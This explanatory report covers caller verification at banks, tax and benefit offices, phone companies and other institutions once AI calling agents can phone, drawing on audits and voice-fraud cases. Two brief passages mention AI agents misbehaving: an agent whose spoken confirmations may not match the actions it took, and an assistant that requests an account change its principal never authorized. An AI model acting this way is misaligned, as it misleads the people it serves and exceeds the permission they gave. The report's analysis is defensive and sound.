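# How institutions that act on phone calls should verify callers once AI agents can phone

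## What a phone call can prove about the caller

Caller verification means deciding whether someone on the phone is who they claim to be, and whether to do what they ask. In this report, an institution is any organisation that acts on requests by phone, including banks, phone companies, clinics, benefit offices, company help desks and small charities. The usual checks date from a time when only humans could hold a conversation. In 2026, software can call a number, talk to whoever answers and ask for a change to an account, on behalf of a customer or a thief.

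On an ordinary call to her bank, a woman gives her name as Ruth Hallam, reads out an account number and date of birth, and asks the clerk to replace the mobile number on the account because she has changed phones. The clerk types in the new number and reads it back.

Changing the phone number on file moves no money and looks routine, but banks often send security codes to that number, and their fraud teams call it when a payment looks odd. If the caller was an impostor, the impostor now receives the codes and the warnings. US bank regulators addressed this risk in August 2021, in joint guidance issued through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC). *Authentication and Access to Financial Institution Services and Systems* puts a change of contact details in the same class as a change of password or enrolled device, and recommends stronger checks for all of them. It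 describes good practice and creates no new legal duty, so a bank whose clerk behaves as this one did has not necessarily broken a rule.

### Identification, authentication, authorization

The clerk had to settle who the caller claimed to be (identification), whether the caller could show it was true (authentication), and whether the caller was allowed to do what they asked for (authorization).

*An Introduction to Computer Security*, an older handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains the difference between identification and authentication using the example of a computer user, Jane Smith, whose user name is JSMITH. Everyone in the office can know her user name, and colleagues need it to send her email. Her password is secret, so typing it shows that the person at the keyboard is Jane.

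In the call to the bank, the name and account number identify the caller, as JSMITH does. The clerk treated the date of birth as the password, but it is a poor one. NIST's *Glossary*, which accompanies the current *Digital Identity Guidelines* by Temoshok, Proud-Madruga and colleagues (2025), defines authentication as proving possession and control of an "authenticator" bound to the account, such as a password or a cryptographic module. Nobody controls a date of birth in that sense, because employers, schools and clinics all have it on file. On this reading, the caller, whether or not she was Ruth Hallam, identified herself twice but never authenticated herself.

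Verifying a caller's identity does not establish whether the caller is authorized to make a change. The real Ruth Hallam might have no right to make the change alone if the account belongs to a company that requires two signatures. FFIEC lists this kind of control for business customers, requiring more than one employee to approve certain transactions. Hallam's son, on the other hand, might be authorized to make the change if he holds her power of attorney.

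Staff who change the number on file after hearing a name, an account number and a birthday have treated identification as if it were also authentication and authorization. FFIEC reports that attackers have frequently deceived call-centre and help-desk staff into resetting passwords and other credentials, and in each case the staff accepted a claim as proof. Part of the reason is that contact centres still commonly ask about personal details because these questions are cheap and familiar, according to TechRadar's *AI voice fraud is exploiting contact centers*.

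A successful check also doesn't prove that the same person stays on the line. The NIST handbook describes this problem for computers, where users log on and then sometimes walk away from their desks. It is worse on the telephone. A customer can answer every security question correctly, then pass the handset to someone else or connect software to finish the conversation, and the clerk may hear only a change of voice.

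### Grounds for believing a caller

During a call, an institution usually has three kinds of evidence about who is calling: what the caller knows, which number the display shows, and how the caller sounds. These correspond loosely to the three means of authentication in the NIST handbook, which are something a person knows, possesses, or is.

Institutions use knowledge questions to check whether a caller knows personal details such as a birth date or a recent payment. A correct answer shows that the caller has the details, but not how they got them.

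The displayed number is a stand-in for possession. If the screen shows the mobile number on Ruth Hallam's account, the clerk infers that the caller is holding Ruth Hallam's phone. Spoofing, which means making a false number appear on the receiver's display, breaks the inference. Even an accurate display says something only about the line. Goldstein and Sattar (2026), in *The voice fraud threat to banking*, make a related point about "branded" calls, which show a business's name before anyone picks up: the label does nothing about impersonation once the call has connected. (Both work for a company that sells fraud detection, though this particular observation doesn't depend on their product.)

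Institutions check a caller's voice in two ways. Some use voice recognition software, which stores a profile of the customer's voice at enrolment and compares each later call against it. Probably far more often, a person just listens. TechRadar gives the example of a clerk who wonders whether the caller sounds like a 32-year-old woman from New York. The clerk has no stored profile and can judge only whether the voice fits the age and sex on the screen, as many strangers' voices would. A voice clone, which is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person, threatens both checks.

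Benda (2026), who heads risk, fraud and cybersecurity at the American Bankers Association, told a US Senate committee in July that hearing someone's voice no longer proves who they are, and that caller ID can show a bank's correct name and number on a fraudulent call. Benda was talking about scam calls to older people, but a bank clerk who answers a fraudulent call is in much the same position.

Several weak signals can add up to a strong one, but only if they could fail separately. Benda describes frauds in which an advertisement, a text message, a phone call and a website each seem to confirm the others because one criminal group controls them all. The same can happen within a single call. A thief with a stolen customer file may get the birth date, address and phone number from the same row, so three matching details are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. A call is unverified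 if the institution acts on it with no check beyond what the caller says, how they sound or which number appears. The bank's conversation with Ruth Hallam was an unverified call, even though it included a security question.

Two further grounds exist, and a call can't supply either by itself.

A phone call can show that the caller has a registered device. The bank sends a one-time code to a phone or app that it enrolled earlier, and the caller reads the code back. This is evidence of possession because the bank chose where to send the code. However, FFIEC notes that a hacker may intercept the code on its way to the customer.

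The other is confirmation through an independent channel, meaning a way of reaching the customer that the institution already had and the caller did not supply. The most common version is the callback, in which the clerk hangs up and calls the customer on a number from the institution's records before acting. Benda similarly advises consumers to hang up and never use a callback number that the caller provided. A callback can establish authorization as well as identity more easily than a code can, because the clerk can ask the customer whether she wants this particular change.

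Codes and callbacks both appear in FFIEC's 2021 examples of enhanced controls for resetting credentials. The same list includes voice recognition, which voice clones have since put in doubt. Both codes and callbacks run into trouble with Ruth Hallam's request, because she says she has changed phones. The code would go to a phone she may no longer have, and the callback would ring it. The two best checks would therefore fail her if she is telling the truth, and an impostor could tell the same story to avoid them. The bank then needs another route that was in place before the call, such as its app on another enrolled device, a letter to the old address or a visit to a branch. FFIEC asks for a set process for lost, stolen and changed devices, including changes to established phone numbers, but leaves each bank to design its own.

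### How a calling agent works

A calling agent is an AI system that places a phone call and holds the conversation itself. The simplest version has four parts. Speech recognition turns the other party's words into text. A language model, a program trained on very large amounts of writing, produces a reply based on that text, its instructions and the conversation so far. Speech synthesis turns the reply into audio. A phone connection carries sound between the software and the telephone network.

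Suppose the clerk asks for the new mobile number. The recogniser turns the question into text, the model writes a reply containing the number, and the synthesiser speaks it to the clerk, who hears it as they would any caller. Synthesis is fast: LiveKit, a company that sells tools for building such systems, puts the typical wait for the first piece of audio at 100 to 200 milliseconds. The software connecting these steps is also mostly available ready-made. A guide from Deepgram, another supplier, shows how to stream a phone call's audio to one service that runs recognition, model and synthesis together and handles turn-taking and interruptions. The agent in the guide answers calls, but one that places them needs the same parts.

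Voice systems that chained separate models together were slow, and the delay helped the person on the other end recognize a machine. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes the company's first voice product, a chain of three models, as slow and stilted. Its successor handled audio within a single model but had to wait for the other person to stop talking. It judged this by silence, so a short pause or background noise could make it speak at the wrong moment. GPT‑Live, released in July 2026, processes incoming sound while it generates its own. It can say "mhmm", stay quiet while someone thinks, or keep chatting while a second model works on a harder question. As developers remove these faults, awkward pauses are becoming a less reliable sign that a caller is a machine.

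GPT‑Live‑1 is also cheap. In September OpenAI opened it to outside developers with support for telephone calls, and OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) lists the voice layer at five cents a minute. A ten-minute call therefore costs fifty cents, plus whatever the developer pays for the phone line and the reasoning model.

In OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide for developers, the application around the voice model controls permissions and business records. The limits on what a calling agent may do are therefore in software that someone else wrote and runs, and the clerk can't see them. If the clerk asks the agent whether it has permission to change a phone number, the answer is more generated speech, which doesn't prove what the software allows. OpenAI also tells developers to test whether the agent's spoken confirmations match the actions it completed,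 since the two can differ.

People often lump calling agents together with robocalls, and US law partly does the same. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, defines robocalls as calls that use an autodialler or contain a prerecorded or artificial voice (archived consumer page, *Latest News and Updates*). Its *Political Campaign Robocalls and Robotexts Rules Consumer Guide* says that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the federal law on such calls. In 2024 the FCC proposed a separate category, the "AI-generated call", in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls*. The proposed definition, reproduced in the law firm Wiley's *FCC Sets October Comment Deadlines on NPRM for AI-Generated Calls and Texts*, depends on whether software generated the voice or the text, so it would seem to cover a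 computer-written message that merely plays from start to finish.

Treating recordings and AI agents alike may be reasonable in a rule about nuisance calls, but it doesn't suit a bank clerk who has to verify a caller. A recording fails at the first security question because it plays the same words whatever the clerk says, while a calling agent can answer the question and carry on the conversation.

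When a human uses a voice clone, the person decides what to say and the software changes only the sound. Whether a machine is conducting the conversation is therefore separate from whether the voice copies a real person's. GPT‑Live, for instance, speaks in ChatGPT with a fixed set of voices and has safeguards against imitating real people. So an agent that phones for Ruth Hallam may sound nothing like her and be honest about not being her.

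### Principals, delegates and impostors

It helps to ask whom the caller is acting for, rather than whether the caller is a machine. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf a call is made, here the account holder, Ruth Hallam. A delegate is a human or a calling agent that phones with the principal's permission, such as an AI assistant that Hallam has told to ring the bank and give it her new number. An impostor is a human or a machine that falsely claims to be the principal or to act for them, such as a man who has bought Hallam's details and wants her security codes sent to his phone.

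On the phone, a customer's AI assistant and a thief impersonating her may be indistinguishable, because both have her account number and date of birth and ask for the same change. Banks have faced this problem on their websites. FFIEC describes two ways that budgeting apps and similar services reach a customer's account. In one, the customer gives the service her password and it logs in as her. In the other, the bank issues the service its own credentials, so the bank can tell the service from the customer. A delegate who phones and recites the customer's details is like a service that logs in with her password. The NIST guidelines offer little help with delegates, because in them the "subject" of a check is a natural person.

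A delegate can also exceed its permission when no impostor is involved. Suppose Ruth Hallam asked her assistant only to find out her balance, and it also requests a change of phone number. The assistant does act for her, but she didn't authorize the change, and the clerk can't discover this by asking for her date of birth. The clerk would need a credential, a checkable statement of who the delegate acts for, what it may do and until when. The change of phone number would fall outside the credential's scope, the list of actions and limits it allows.

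Not every call needs all this verification. A clerk can tell anyone the branch's opening hours, and can probably freeze a card on a stranger's word, since a false report only inconveniences the real customer and a true one may protect her account. Unfreezing the card requires stronger proof. FFIEC's signs of a high-risk transaction are its size, the sensitivity of the information, whether anyone can reverse it, and how likely and how damaging fraud would be. Ruth Hallam's new number involves no money but is still high-risk by the other criteria. Every institution that answers a phone therefore needs to decide which requests its staff may settle on the call itself, whether the caller is a person or an AI, and what further checks they must make before acting on the others.

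## Which institutions act on unverified calls

Banks are an obvious target for false callers, but pension providers, mobile carriers and emergency services also act on phone calls. Some calls lead an institution to release money or access, for instance by paying a pension or other benefit into a new account, moving a mobile number to another handset or resetting a password. Some lead it to disclose information, such as a tax record. Others lead it to dispatch a response, usually police, firefighters or an ambulance, to an address the caller gave, so a false report can bring armed police to a stranger's home.

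The difference matters most after an institution has acted on a false call, because it can't undo every mistake. It can sometimes recover money, and it can reset a password again, but it can't take back a tax record that a clerk has read aloud. Police can turn round only if someone discovers the lie before they arrive.

The table's rows from the top through health insurance are based on regulations, audits, tests and customer pages. The remaining rows describe a typical call, and a particular school or shop may ask for more or less than the table shows.

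| Institution | What a call can set in motion | What staff ask for first | Can they undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail banks | Payments, balance enquiries, new contact details | A voice match from a registered number, or a customer or card number with a security number or questions | Contact details, yes; a payment, not always |
| Phone companies | Moving a number to a new SIM card; reading out call records | For a SIM change, in 2019 tests, a PIN, a code or account details; for call records, a password | The SIM change, yes; not the use of the number meanwhile |
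| Corporate IT help desks | A new password or login device | Differs by company; US bank regulators suggest a code or a callback | The reset, yes; not the copying of files |
| Tax offices | Disclosure of tax records; a new address | Name, address, tax number, birth date; sometimes more | A refund cheque, if stopped in time; a disclosure, no |
| Benefit offices | A new bank account for payments | Personal details on file (US Social Security, until April 2025) | They can pay again, but seldom recover the lost money |
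| Health insurance (US public marketplace) | Subsidised cover | An application, sometimes made through a broker | They can end the cover; the subsidy has gone to the insurer |
| Brokers | A sale of shares, a withdrawal | Account number and security details | Only by buying back at the new price |
| Company payment desks | A transfer, or new bank details for a supplier | Name, company, invoice | Only if a bank stops the money |
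| Clinics | Test results, appointments | Patient's name and birth date | An appointment, yes; a disclosure, no |
| Pharmacies | Medicine on a phoned prescription | Names of prescriber and patient | Not once someone has taken it |
| Utilities | Starting or ending supply, a new billing address | Name, address, account number | Usually |
| Charities | A card donation, a grantee's new bank details, emergency aid | Card details, or the name of the grantee or applicant | A donation, yes; aid and grants, often not |
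| Schools | Handing a child to another adult | Names of caller and child | No |
| Shops and restaurants | An order, a booking, a refund | Name, phone number, sometimes a card | An order, until someone prepares it |
| Emergency lines | Police, fire engine, ambulance | Location and what is happening | Only before arrival |

### Redirected payments

The most detailed evidence on routine phone checks comes from US government agencies, whose inspectors general (auditors independent of agency management) can listen to recorded calls. The Social Security Administration (SSA) pays retirement and disability benefits and answers calls on a national 800 number. Until April 2025, its staff would change the bank account where a person's benefit was paid if the caller confirmed personal details the agency had on file. The SSA Office of the Inspector General examined these changes in *Direct Deposit Changes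 by Social Security Administration 800-number Staff* (2025). Auditors randomly sampled 225 of the 74,916 people whose records showed such a change in October 2024, listened to each call and looked at the screens that staff had open. Staff had not properly verified the caller in 77 cases, or 34 percent.

The 34 percent is the share of calls in which staff skipped the check, not a fraud rate. By April 2025 the auditors had found no misdirected payment among those 77 calls. Most people who phone to change their bank details are presumably who they say they are, so a skipped check rarely has consequences, and staff rarely learn that they should have made it. In another 145 calls staff followed the policy, but they checked only personal details. The remaining three calls weren't bank changes.

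The auditors had originally wanted to study calls that were followed by missing payments. They picked out 3,109 people whose bank details staff had changed by phone in the last three months of 2023, who then reported a missing payment, and whose details then changed again. In a random sample of 200, they found 82 people who had lost a total of $173,021 to unauthorized changes. From this they estimated that about 1,197 people had lost $2.2 million, about $2 million of which SSA had still not recovered by April 2025. They couldn't find out whether staff had asked those callers the right questions, because SSA kept recordings for only 60 days at the time and its systems didn't show which checks staff had made.

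If late 2023 was about as busy as October 2024, staff made some 225,000 changes in those three months, and roughly one in 190 misdirected a benefit. This rough estimate leaves out anyone whose case didn't follow the auditors' pattern. Victims could lose a month's income, and it could happen twice. One man lost a $1,343 retirement payment in November 2023. The agency replaced it and put a fraud alert on his record. The following May, someone changed his bank details again despite the alert and took $1,386.

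In another case, the caller changed a Nebraska woman's bank details and also changed her address to one in North Carolina, so SSA mailed the notice of the new bank account there.

SSA normally pays the beneficiary again, so the public bears most of the loss. But 19 of the 82 people in the sample, including two who had died, still had no replacement payment in April 2025. An earlier audit by the SSA Office of the Inspector General, which started from phone changes made in September or October 2011, found 3,386 records with a similar pattern. Auditors interviewed 33 of the beneficiaries and confirmed that some changes were unauthorized. At that time, too, the agency relied mainly on its phone staff to identify callers. SSA tightened its rules for phone changes in April 2025.

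Any organisation that makes regular payments can get a call asking it to change the account it pays. The caller might tell a company's payment desk that a supplier has changed banks, or tell a charity that a grantee has. The caller doesn't ask for money, and if the organisation updates its records, the next scheduled payment goes to the new account without anyone deciding again to send it. Requests for urgent transfers are more conspicuous but can also succeed. Goldstein and Sattar mention a finance worker who sent $25 million after a call in which software imitated the chief financial officer's voice.

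### Tax refunds and the people who phone for taxpayers

Getting money through a phone call takes more steps at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. Staff can correct a misspelt name on request, and can change an address once the caller has confirmed the old one. *Authenticating Callers' Identity on Business and Practitioner Telephone Lines* (2025), by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), describes a fraud in which staff gave businesses' tax information to callers without properly checking who they were, and the fraudsters then filed false payroll tax returns that claimed refunds.

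Investigators counted more than $93 million in fraudulent refund cheques issued to 20 businesses. They stopped payment on most of the cheques, but banks paid at least $2.7 million. A broader search of the agency's records found about $56 million in suspect cheques issued between January 2023 and July 2024 and linked to 150 employer numbers.

Most of the $93 million was safe because paper cheques take time to arrive and can be cancelled. The US government has since ordered an end to most paper cheques, and TIGTA expects this to stop this fraud. But electronic payment may leave less time to catch the next fraud. FFIEC lists shorter processing windows among the risks banks should weigh when offering digital payments.

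IRS staff had also recorded the fraudsters' earlier requests in the account notes. IRS procedure requires staff to read those notes when the system flags possible identity theft, but the staff who took later calls didn't always do so. TIGTA thinks they might have refused the later requests if they had read the notes.

The IRS runs a separate phone line for accountants and other tax professionals who call on behalf of their clients. TIGTA's *Actions Were Not Taken to Timely Strengthen Practitioner Priority Service Telephone Line* found that fraudsters had used it to file more than 4,800 tax returns. According to The Tax Adviser's *Fraudsters get $47 million from Practitioner Priority Service line scheme*, the IRS detected 4,254 of the claims but failed to stop another 574. IRS staff had raised the problem as early as August 2021, and the agency added checks in April 2024. Staff who answer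 the line can now use a dashboard to verify a tax professional's identity during the call, before they release any tax return transcript (a printout of the return's main figures).

An office that deals with people calling on a client's behalf has to establish who the caller is and whether the client appointed them. For years, fraudsters got past the IRS's checks on both, even though the callers it had to check were in a licensed or registered trade, and personal AI assistants have no such register.

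### Applicants who don't exist

All the cases so far involve a caller who pretends to be, or to act for, a real person. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) instead invented people and applied for subsidised health insurance in their names. Bagdoyan (2025), who directs forensic audits at GAO, told a House hearing in December 2025 that the federal marketplace had approved nearly all of them.

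InsuranceNewsNet's *ACA marketplace allowed possible fraud through fake enrollees, GAO says* (2025) reports that GAO submitted four fake applications in 2024, two on the government's website and two by phoning an insurance broker, who filled in the forms. All four succeeded, and together they cost the government about $2,350 a month in subsidies to insurers. Four applications are too few to estimate the rate of fraud across the marketplace, but they show a limit of verifying callers by calling them back, because an institution has no phone number on record for a first-time applicant. Charities that hand out emergency aid have the same problem with everyone they haven't helped before.

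### Phone numbers and logins

Phone companies can move a customer's number to a new SIM card, the chip that ties the number to a handset. In *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps*, Lee, Kaiser and colleagues at Princeton tested how easily a stranger could get a company to do this. They opened 50 prepaid accounts, ten at each of five US companies. Between May and July 2019, research assistants phoned customer service and asked to move each number. They played attackers who knew only the customer's name and phone number, and they didn't try to charm or pressure anyone.

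The companies granted 39 of the 50 requests. AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon granted all 30 they received, Tracfone six of ten, and US Mobile three of ten.

The successes had two causes. In the 30 successes at the three large companies, staff asked questions but accepted a right answer about recent calls or the last payment, which a stranger can find out or influence. Better questions would have stopped these. Staff also accepted a right answer after the caller had failed other questions, whereas FFIEC recommends that banks lock online users out after a number of wrong passwords. In the nine successes at Tracfone and US Mobile, the simulated attacker couldn't answer any of the questions, but staff moved the number anyway. The companies' software let them do so without completing a check, so better questions would not have helped.

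These results are seven years old. T-Mobile told the researchers in January 2020 that it had stopped using call logs to identify customers, and the other companies may have changed their practices. The study mainly covered prepaid accounts, which poorer customers are more likely to have. The researchers also tried one contract account at each of the three large companies and thought the checks on contract accounts might be stronger, but three accounts are too few to confirm this.

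The FCC has since addressed both causes in a rule, listed under *Privacy of Customer Information* in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR). Before a SIM change, phone companies may not rely on biographical details, account information, recent payments or call records to authenticate the customer. They must also keep staff from seeing a customer's data until the customer has been authenticated. But as of June 2026 companies didn't have to comply. According to the law firm Nelson Mullins, the White House budget office approved the SIM rules in January 2025, but they still needed a published notice to take effect.

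Corporate IT help desks control access to employee accounts, and a single login may open a whole company's files. FFIEC's advice to banks lists security administrators, remote workers and senior managers among high-risk users. A junior technician is likely to find these people the hardest to refuse. FFIEC also suggests that help desks watch for calls that don't fit the person's usual location or way of getting in touch. A technician could apply this check to both human and AI callers, but a first call from an employee's legitimate AI assistant would look as unusual as an impostor's.

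### What banks promise their customers

Banks describe their phone checks on customer pages, but these pages can't show how often staff follow the procedure. At the British bank Santander, customers enrolled in voice recognition call from a registered number and speak a set phrase. Those who haven't enrolled and can't call from a registered number give a personal ID or card number and a security number (*Telephone Banking*). Lloyds Bank offers security questions when the voice check fails, perhaps because of background noise (*Voice ID*). Consumers Credit Union in the US lets members use a password or security questions instead of voice recognition (*Identity Voice*).

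Callers can often get through without passing the voice check, however strong it is. An impostor who expects to fail it can choose to answer security questions instead, or claim to have a bad line. To judge a bank's phone security, a customer needs to know the weakest check its staff will accept, but advertisements for voice recognition tend to describe the newest one.

Ulster Bank's *Voice ID* describes a system that checks customers more thoroughly when they enrol than when they call later. To enrol, a customer supplies a customer number, a PIN, a password and a one-time code sent to a mobile phone. After that, the bank identifies the customer by voice. The page calls this the most secure way to protect an account because nobody can copy a voiceprint, but voice cloning has made that claim out of date.

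It is harder to establish how many impostors call banks. Goldstein and Sattar say roughly one banking call in 750 is flagged as potentially fraudulent, but they give no source, and a flagged call isn't necessarily a fraud. They also note that banks with small fraud teams or tight budgets take longer to adopt new detection tools, which seems likely to be true of other institutions too.

### Information given out

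A customer may never find out that a clerk has disclosed their information, because nothing disappears from their account. The best test of such disclosures was done at the IRS and is more than 25 years old. For TIGTA's *The Internal Revenue Service Needs to Improve Telephone Authentication Practices* (2000), auditors made 100 calls between November 1998 and January 1999 to ask about their own and relatives' tax accounts. The calls included high-risk features for which IRS rules required staff to verify at least two details beyond name, address, Social Security number and date of birth.

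Staff checked the four basic details, but in 65 of the 100 calls they then asked too few extra questions. They asked 31 callers none and 34 callers only one. The callers were genuine, so the result doesn't measure how many impostors would have got through.

Even if staff had followed the rules perfectly, the protection would have been poor. The auditors found that eight of the 12 details on the IRS's list were already on sale online. In 49 calls, staff asked for something that was not on sale, but in 34 of those the only such detail was filing status (single, married and so on), which a stranger could guess in a few tries. The auditors recommended questions whose answers only the IRS and the taxpayer would know. Managers chose training instead because they thought more questions would burden callers and staff. In 2025 TIGTA again recommended educating staff and requiring them to authenticate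 callers properly, and the agency again responded with a training course and a reminder.

Clerks also leak information while trying to help. In the Princeton study, one AT&T representative told a caller whether each guess at a payment date was closer or further away than the last. US Mobile staff read out all or part of the billing address as a hint before they had verified the caller. The staff could see the answers on their screens, and customer service usually rewards this kind of help.

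Phone companies have had a stricter rule for call records since 2007, when the FCC acted against people who obtained them by posing as customers. Staff may discuss the records with a caller only if the caller gives a password. Otherwise, they must mail the records to the address on file or call the customer at the account's phone number. The address must have been on file for at least 30 days, and when someone changes it, the company must notify the customer without using the new address. SSA's notice to North Carolina would have broken both address rules if they had applied to benefits.

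A US phone company must get a password or call the customer back before it reads out a list of their calls, but the specific rule on moving a customer's number to someone else's phone has not yet taken effect.

Clinics hold information that is at least as sensitive. US health privacy rules require them to verify the identity of anyone they don't know who asks for a patient's records, but clinics can largely choose how.

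### Gifts, orders and prescriptions

A small organisation can lose more from a call that redirects an outgoing payment than from one that brings money in, and the same volunteer may handle both. If someone phones a charity and donates with a stolen card number, the charity will probably have to return the gift and pay a fee. If the charity changes a grantee's bank details over the phone, a whole grant may go to a thief.

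Shops and restaurants mostly face less risk from false calls. A false order wastes a meal and a false booking leaves a table empty, so a restaurant that rang back every customer would spend more than it saved. A refund to a different card is riskier because the shop pays out money. The audits at SSA and the IRS relied on call recordings, account logs or a team of test callers. A shop that takes orders on the owner's mobile has none of these and may learn about a false call only from the loss.

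Schools have less room for error, because nobody can undo the release of a child to the wrong adult. But they normally have parents' phone numbers before any call comes in, which is an advantage over the emergency-aid charity. If a caller says an unfamiliar uncle will collect a pupil today, the secretary can ring the parent on the number on file.

Pharmacists have long accepted prescriptions by phone. For the most tightly controlled medicines, US drug regulations allow this only in an emergency and require a written prescription to follow. A pharmacist who doesn't know the prescriber must make a reasonable effort to check that the call came from a registered prescriber, such as by calling back the number listed in the telephone directory. Like a bank's callback to a customer, this can confirm that the doctor exists and made the call, but the pharmacist still has to judge whether the prescription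 suits the patient.

### False emergencies

In December 2017 a man in Los Angeles phoned the authorities in Wichita, Kansas, and said that he had shot his father and was holding relatives hostage. Police went to the address he gave and shot dead Andrew Finch, a 28-year-old who had come to his front door and had nothing to do with the call. Americans call this kind of false report "swatting", after the heavily armed SWAT teams it is meant to summon.

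Emergency lines can't ask for a password as a bank can, because they have no customers to set one up with in advance. Many honest callers don't know the person in danger, and some may be using a borrowed phone or be too frightened to give their name. If dispatchers held back ambulances until callers proved their identity, some people would die. Proof of identity would also do little to show that an emergency is real, since people can lie under their own names.

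The dispatcher needs to know whether the event is happening. Other calls about the same incident, someone who answers the phone at the address, or officers who look before they act can provide evidence, and staff can gather it while help is on its way. The people who arrive are then mainly responsible for being cautious. Officers who know that a report rests on a single unverified call have reason to treat whoever opens the door as a possible victim of a false report.

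## What recorded voice frauds show

Most callers in the Social Security and tax audits were genuine, so skipping a check usually did no harm. In publicised frauds an impostor got through, and the details show what persuaded the person who acted and which check would have stopped the fraud. They also show that the evidence that the voice was synthetic is often weak.

### Fideuram, February 2026

Fideuram is the private banking arm of Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's largest lender. On 23 February 2026 its chairman, Paolo Molesini, got a WhatsApp message from someone posing as Carlo Messina, Intesa's chief executive. By 25 February Fideuram had sent €95 million abroad. The newspaper Corriere della Sera first reported the case in September.

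Williams (2026), in *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp*, follows the reconstruction in a Milan court's seizure decree. Molesini noticed that the message came from a different number than the one he had for Messina, but its familiar tone and references convinced him. The sender said that Intesa was buying a foreign bank and that the payments had to go through Fideuram to prevent leaks.

A man then got in touch, using the name of a real lawyer at the international firm A&O Shearman. He asked Molesini to sign a confidentiality agreement, then sent a power of attorney that seemed to carry the signatures of Intesa's top managers, and eleven payment instructions on the law firm's headed paper. According to Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), Molesini knew the lawyer personally and thought he recognised his voice on the phone. The size of the deal didn't expose the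 fraud either, since Fideuram manages €450 billion.

The payments also involved the bank's head of finance and treasury, who might have stopped them. The fraudsters had written to him too, posing as the company's chief executive, and told him to expect a request from Molesini for urgent, confidential transfers. The request he then received matched that message.

Two senior people took part in the payments, which is roughly what FFIEC recommends for business customers, but both got their information from the same gang. Neither called Messina on a number the bank already held, though Molesini had one. The lawyer's call may have felt like a confirmation, but it couldn't verify the request because the gang had arranged it.

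According to Williams, the first payment, €4.98 million, went to a Portuguese company's account at Banco BPI on 23 February. Six more went to other Portuguese companies the next day. On 25 February four payments totalling €42.565 million went to an account at the Bank of China in Hong Kong. That same day Banco BPI told Fideuram that the transfers looked suspicious, and the scheme collapsed. (Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) credits Fideuram with spotting the irregularities.) Fideuram got back all the money sent to Hong Kong on 25 February, but the authorities froze only about a quarter of the money sent to Portugal on the two days before.

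Press accounts disagree about how much is missing. Reuters, citing two unnamed sources, reports roughly €53 million recovered and some €36 million missing, which leaves about €6 million unexplained. TechSpot's *Scammers used an AI voice clone and a fake WhatsApp message* also reports €53 million recovered but treats the rest, which would be €42 million, as lost. il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l’IA truffate tre banche* (2026) reports €59 million recovered and €36 million missing, which add up to the full €95 million.

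The decree's figures, as Williams reports them, do add up. Of €95.18 million, €42.565 million was recovered from Hong Kong, €13.1 million was frozen in Portugal and about €39.5 million was lost. La Stampa's *Banche, truffa con l'Ai* also gives €39.5 million, which is the best-supported figure for the loss. About €53 million went to Portugal and €43 million to Hong Kong, which is nearly the same split as in the other numbers. Those numbers may therefore come from confusing where the money was sent with what happened to it, though this is a guess.

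The evidence for a cloned voice is weaker. Reuters attributes the claim to its two sources, and Il Post attributes it to Corriere della Sera. In Williams's account of the decree, a man simply introduces himself as the lawyer. Zazoom's *Una telefonata dall’ad di Intesa* (2026), which summarises the newspaper Il Fatto Quotidiano, describes a WhatsApp call with the false chief executive himself. None of these accounts cites a recording or a technical analysis of the call. TechSpot, citing Reuters, writes that there were no humans behind the call, but Reuters' sources said only that the callers used AI to replicate the lawyer's voice. That description fits a person using voice-changing software as well as it fits a calling agent. The voice clone is plausible, since a lawyer who speaks at conferences leaves recordings online, but it remains an allegation.

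Molesini resigned in March, citing personal reasons. According to Reuters, neither he nor any other Fideuram executive is under investigation. Milan prosecutors have one suspect, whom investigators found by tracing a small part of the money through cryptocurrency.

Il Giornale reports that the same prosecutors are looking at two more bank frauds and suspect voice clones in both. In one, a manager authorised about €24 million of payments in May 2026. The authorities recovered part of the money in Barcelona after it had passed through Singapore, Hong Kong and Bahrain. The other fraud cost a smaller bank about €2 million. La Stampa names the victims as Banca Ifis and a cooperative bank. The prosecutors haven't connected the three cases.

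### The false defence minister, February 2025

A year before the Fideuram fraud, some of Italy's richest business people took calls that appeared to come from government offices in Rome. According to Tech360.tv, a supposed defence ministry official would hand the phone to a man claiming to be the minister, Guido Crosetto. The man said he needed money to free journalists kidnapped in the Middle East, and that the state could not be seen to pay. The journalists didn't exist, but the story was timely. Bloomberg's *Italian elite targeted by scammers using AI voice impersonation* (2025) notes that Iran had released the Italian journalist Cecilia Sala from a Tehran prison only weeks earlier.

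Massimo Moratti, an oil businessman and former owner of the football club Inter Milan, paid the callers in two transfers of just over €470,000 each to a Dutch account, according to L'Unione Sarda's *Fraud in the name of Minister Crosetto*. StratNews Global reports that he expected the Bank of Italy to reimburse him. The callers also asked him for another million, according to ANSA's *Crosetto fraud suspect has grave criminal record history* (2025).

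Moratti could judge the call by the displayed number, the minister's voice and a story that fitted the news. He could have checked it by ringing the ministry's public switchboard. His bank was badly placed to stop the transfers, because Moratti really was the one ordering them, and even a perfect identity check would have let them through.

Officials had expected the money to be hard to retrieve, but police traced it to the Netherlands and froze it within days of his complaint, according to a Reuters report archived in the AI Incident Database.

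Unlike most frauds, this one left a partial record of the people who refused. The press named at least nine targets, among them Giorgio Armani, Prada's Patrizio Bertelli and the family behind the Beretta firearms company, and prosecutors believe that only Moratti paid. The Berettas suspected a scam at once, according to L'Unione Sarda's *The scam in the name of Crosetto*. At the eyewear company EssilorLuxottica, someone claiming to be the minister's secretary asked to speak to top management and requested an urgent call back on a Belgian number, saying the minister was at a delicate NATO meeting. The company refused. Calling that number would not have verified the caller's identity, because the caller had supplied it.

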